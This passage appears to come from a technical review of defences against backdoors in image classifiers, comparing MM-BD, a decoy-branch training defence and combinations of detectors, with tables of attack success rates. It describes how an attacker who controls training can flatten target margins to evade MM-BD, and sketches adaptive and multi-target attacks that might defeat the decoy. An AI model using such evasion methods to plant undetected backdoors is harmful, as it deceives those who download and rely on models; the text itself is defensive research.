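MM-BD still assumes that the backdoor is strong and that some classes aren't targets. Among clean-label attacks, it caught ten of ten models when the ASR was 94.1%, six when it was 65.1%, and one when it was 11.3%. If every class is a target, none stands out in the outlier test, and the defender needs known clean models to set a threshold. With such a threshold, the margins separated targets from other classes almost perfectly, but each pair of classes in that test had its own trigger. A single white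 square with ten targets might not give any class an unusual margin, because the square alone doesn't determine the output.

Clean models can fail the test too, because a class can have an unusually large margin if it has a natural trigger or far more training pictures than the others. The search also relies on small changes to the input, so it is poorly suited to text.

An attacker who controls training can remove the large target margin that MM-BD looks for. Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained a backdoored model while holding down the target's margin and raising the margins of the other classes. MM-BD didn't flag the model, although the trigger still worked 96.0% of the time. Clean accuracy was 88.8%, two or three points lower than usual, and the extra training took less than 11 hours. This is a serious weakness in a detector meant for downloaded models, because a malicious supplier controls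 the training. An attacker who can only poison a dataset can't use this method.

### A decoy that learns the trigger first

Zhu and colleagues rely on how easily a model learns the trigger. The side branch in their defence acts as a decoy. It is only two or three layers deep in their main tests, and runs directly from the picture to the final classifier. It is too small to be good at recognising dogs, but early in training it learns the trigger faster than the main network does. The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of the main network's prediction $P_o$ and the decoy's prediction $P_h$:

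$$P=w_oP_o+w_hP_h,\qquad w_o=\frac{E(P_o)}{E(P_o)+E(P_h)},\qquad w_h=1-w_o$$

Here $E$ is entropy, so the less certain branch gets more weight. This weighting helps because the decoy also learns some easy ordinary pictures early on. The decoy is confident about them, so the main network gets most of the weight and has to learn them too. Four extra terms in the loss push the two branches apart and keep the decoy learning as it did early on, which stops the main network from learning the trigger later. Removing any one of these terms raised the average ASR over five attacks from 0.5% to at least 30%. After training, the defender deletes the decoy.

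Zhu and colleagues compared it with ten other defences. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, over ten attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.7% | 20.6% | 65.4% |
| NAD | 88.6% | 10.3% | 32.8% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 83.7% | 28.2% | 94.2% |
| V&B | 92.9% | 4.3% | 25.6% |
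| PDB | 81.7% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Decoy branch | 93.4% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The highest ASRs for the other five defences ranged from 16.3% to 96.6%. By the minimax measure, only PDB comes close to the decoy, and its clean accuracy is almost 12 points lower. In a test on another network, training with the decoy took only 27% longer than normal training. The decoy reduced the ASR to 0.3% for Narcissus, an attack that no defence handled well in Abad and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-100, but with five other attacks.

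The size of the decoy matters for complex triggers. On a smaller network, a two-layer decoy reduced WaNet's ASR to 1.3%, but one layer left it at 81.7% and three layers at 80.4%. Zhu and colleagues chose the size using a rule based on the main network's design. The rule also worked on ResNet-18, so their choice wasn't just luck. They suggest adjusting the decoy when new attacks appear, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether an adjustment helps.

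The weight of one loss term causes the same problem. On traffic signs, the defence failed when this weight was below 2, while on CIFAR-10 a clean-label attack succeeded whenever it was above 1. A defender with a new dataset would have no safe way to choose the weight.

Zhu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the defence and the network and computed a faint pattern for each poisoned picture. One pattern made the poison harder to learn quickly, another kept the decoy from learning it, and the third made its features resemble those of clean pictures. The first two attacks had an ASR above 99% without the defence and at most 0.01% with it, and the third attack's ASR fell from 80.8% to 1.9%. The patterns seem to have been specific to the attacker's own copy of the model, and they lost their effect when the defender trained a new one.

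These attacks all tried to disguise a simple rule, but an attacker could instead choose a rule that is hard for a small branch to learn. All the tests had a single target class. Nobody seems to have tested the decoy against an attack with ten targets, which defeated Anti-Backdoor Learning. Such an attack might also defeat the decoy, because the decoy is deliberately bad at recognising the true class.

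### When a second defence helps

The three limits stop different attackers.

| What the defence limits | How an attacker can get outside the limit | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned examples | Insert more, or poison an earlier stage of training | Access to more data |
| Size of the target's margin | Flatten the margins, or use a weak backdoor | Control of training, or a willingness to fail often |
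| Ease of learning the trigger | Make the output depend on the true class | Several targets, and enough poison to teach them |

An image company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on pictures from the web could be attacked by the supplier or by whoever posted the pictures. It could run MM-BD on the download and then fine-tune with a partition vote, since each defence works against an attacker that the other can't stop. Adding the decoy to MM-BD would help less against a white square trigger with ten targets, because that attack may evade both MM-BD and the decoy.

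The same reasoning applies to detectors. Let $D_i(a)$ be the chance that detector $i$ catches attack $a$, and let $F_i$ be its false-alarm rate. A defender who flags a model whenever either of two detectors does so has

$$D(a)\ge\max\{D_1(a),D_2(a)\},\qquad \max\{F_1,F_2\}\le F\le F_1+F_2$$

As with the TrojAI detectors, the second defence improves worst-case detection only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. On clean models, it can only add false alarms.

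ABS is weak against the faint chessboard and PT-RED is weak against patches, so together they catch nearly all of the chessboard and BadNets models. Both are poor at detecting the single-colour patch, and the pair catches only 56.7% of those models. Combining them also raises false alarms to ten of the 30 clean models. Separately, the two detectors had two and seven false alarms, which add up to at most nine, so the combined figure probably comes from another run. MM-BD alone does better on its worst trigger and has only four false alarms.

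False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. At these rates, if ten of 1,000 models had a backdoor, the pair would flag around 330 clean models and MM-BD around 130.

Combining repairs raises no false alarms, but each repair may reduce accuracy. Wang, Xiang and colleagues also developed a repair that caps each neuron's activation. It reduced the average ASR of their first group of adaptive attacks, some of which MM-BD had missed, to 2.3%. With 20 clean pictures per class, however, the chessboard trigger still worked more than 99% of the time after this repair, even though MM-BD usually detects that trigger. NAD reduced the chessboard trigger's ASR to about 3% but lowered clean accuracy by nine or ten points. Using both repairs would cover more triggers but would probably also reduce the accuracy of clean models.

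Combining defences can also invalidate a guarantee. Levine and Feizi's guarantee holds for any repeatable training method that uses only the data in its own part. A defender can therefore train each model with a decoy and keep the guarantee, although the decoy may work less well with so few pictures. Filtering the whole dataset for outliers first can void the guarantee, because one poisoned picture could change which other pictures the filter removes and so affect many models. The defender keeps the guarantee only if the filter judges each picture without comparing it with the others.
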